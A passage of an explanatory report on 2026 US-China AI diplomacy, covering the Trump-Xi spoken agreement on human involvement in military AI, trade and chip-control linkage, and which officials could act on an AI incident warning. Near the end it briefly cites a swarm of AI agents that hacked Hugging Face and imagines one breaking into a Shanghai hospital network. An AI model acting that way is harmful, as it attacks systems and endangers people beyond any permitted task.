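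The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in three slightly different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version, which is the broadest, would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the others might not. Human involvement can also mean very little if an officer approves whatever the machine recommends.

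Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so it had no text that could settle which version the presidents accepted. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. It covers far more than the one in Lima did, but it is much weaker evidence of what China has promised, because the only detailed account comes from an American official on television.

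Unofficial groups had done more to prepare for an agreement like this than for any of the others. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had spent years on military AI, including the meaning of human control, and Sun had proposed in May that the governments build on their nuclear agreement. But without a text, the agreement's wording can't be compared with the teams' glossary, and extending a rule from nuclear weapons to other weapons is an obvious next step. Trump and Xi will probably meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

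### Trade and domestic politics

Trade negotiations explain some of the timing. In May, Fudan University scholars cited a Reuters report that the two countries' trade teams were now coordinating AI issues, because they already met often. The scholars expected this to tilt the talks towards trade. The September discussion of AI did take place within trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered it in one sentence at the end of the story.

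Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Instead, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If China had agreed to talks on AI safety only to obtain chips, it would have had good reason to withdraw. It may still have hoped for concessions later, or it may have agreed because a dialogue required little of it and helped to protect other gains, such as tariff cuts and a trade truce due to expire in January.

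Chinese commentators offered another explanation in July, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). Some American motives were also less cooperative than the official announcements suggest. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue helped the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps exploit them. A government can therefore value official talks for intelligence even if it doesn't share the scientists' hopes.

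Trump's views are hard to reconcile with his officials' diplomacy. On 22 September he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Yet his Treasury Secretary had just proposed an official warning system to China. Spoken agreements and short announcements suit a president in this position because they give his critics little to quote and make it easier for either side to deny later that it promised anything.

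The Chinese leadership has domestic reasons to want warnings. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule by causing nationwide chaos, and that Beijing probably expects such a system to come from an American company that is rushing. If that is right, Chinese leaders did not need Western scientists to tell them that getting warnings was in their interest.

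### Which officials could act on a warning

Agreements between presidents need officials who can carry them out, and Asia Society argues that neither government has put the necessary expertise and authority in the same place. CAISI has the most expertise in testing advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department has tested models in secret for nuclear risks since 2024, but Bessent runs the talks with China, with a small staff at a department that has not traditionally worked on AI.

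In China, this division of authority limits what the IDAIS signatories can achieve even when officials listen to them. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads and where Fu Ying is honorary dean. Both have signed several of the scientists' statements, which gives the scientists a route into government. But Asia Society judges that the ministry has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the regulators, planners and security agencies that deal with AI at home. The scientists' ideas may therefore reach diplomats but not the officials who set domestic AI policy.

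Asia Society nevertheless considers people like Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that official talks will need. This may be the most useful thing the dialogues can offer now that the governments are talking, but the scientists can offer it only if invited. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a Washington audience in October that a "green light from the top in China" mattered a great deal, China Daily reported. He suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time.

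Companies are the other missing participants. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed warning system had no role for the private sector, although a developer will usually learn of an accident before its government does. If a swarm of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, their developer would have to tell Washington, an American agency would have to decide to inform Beijing, and somebody in Beijing would have to answer. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.
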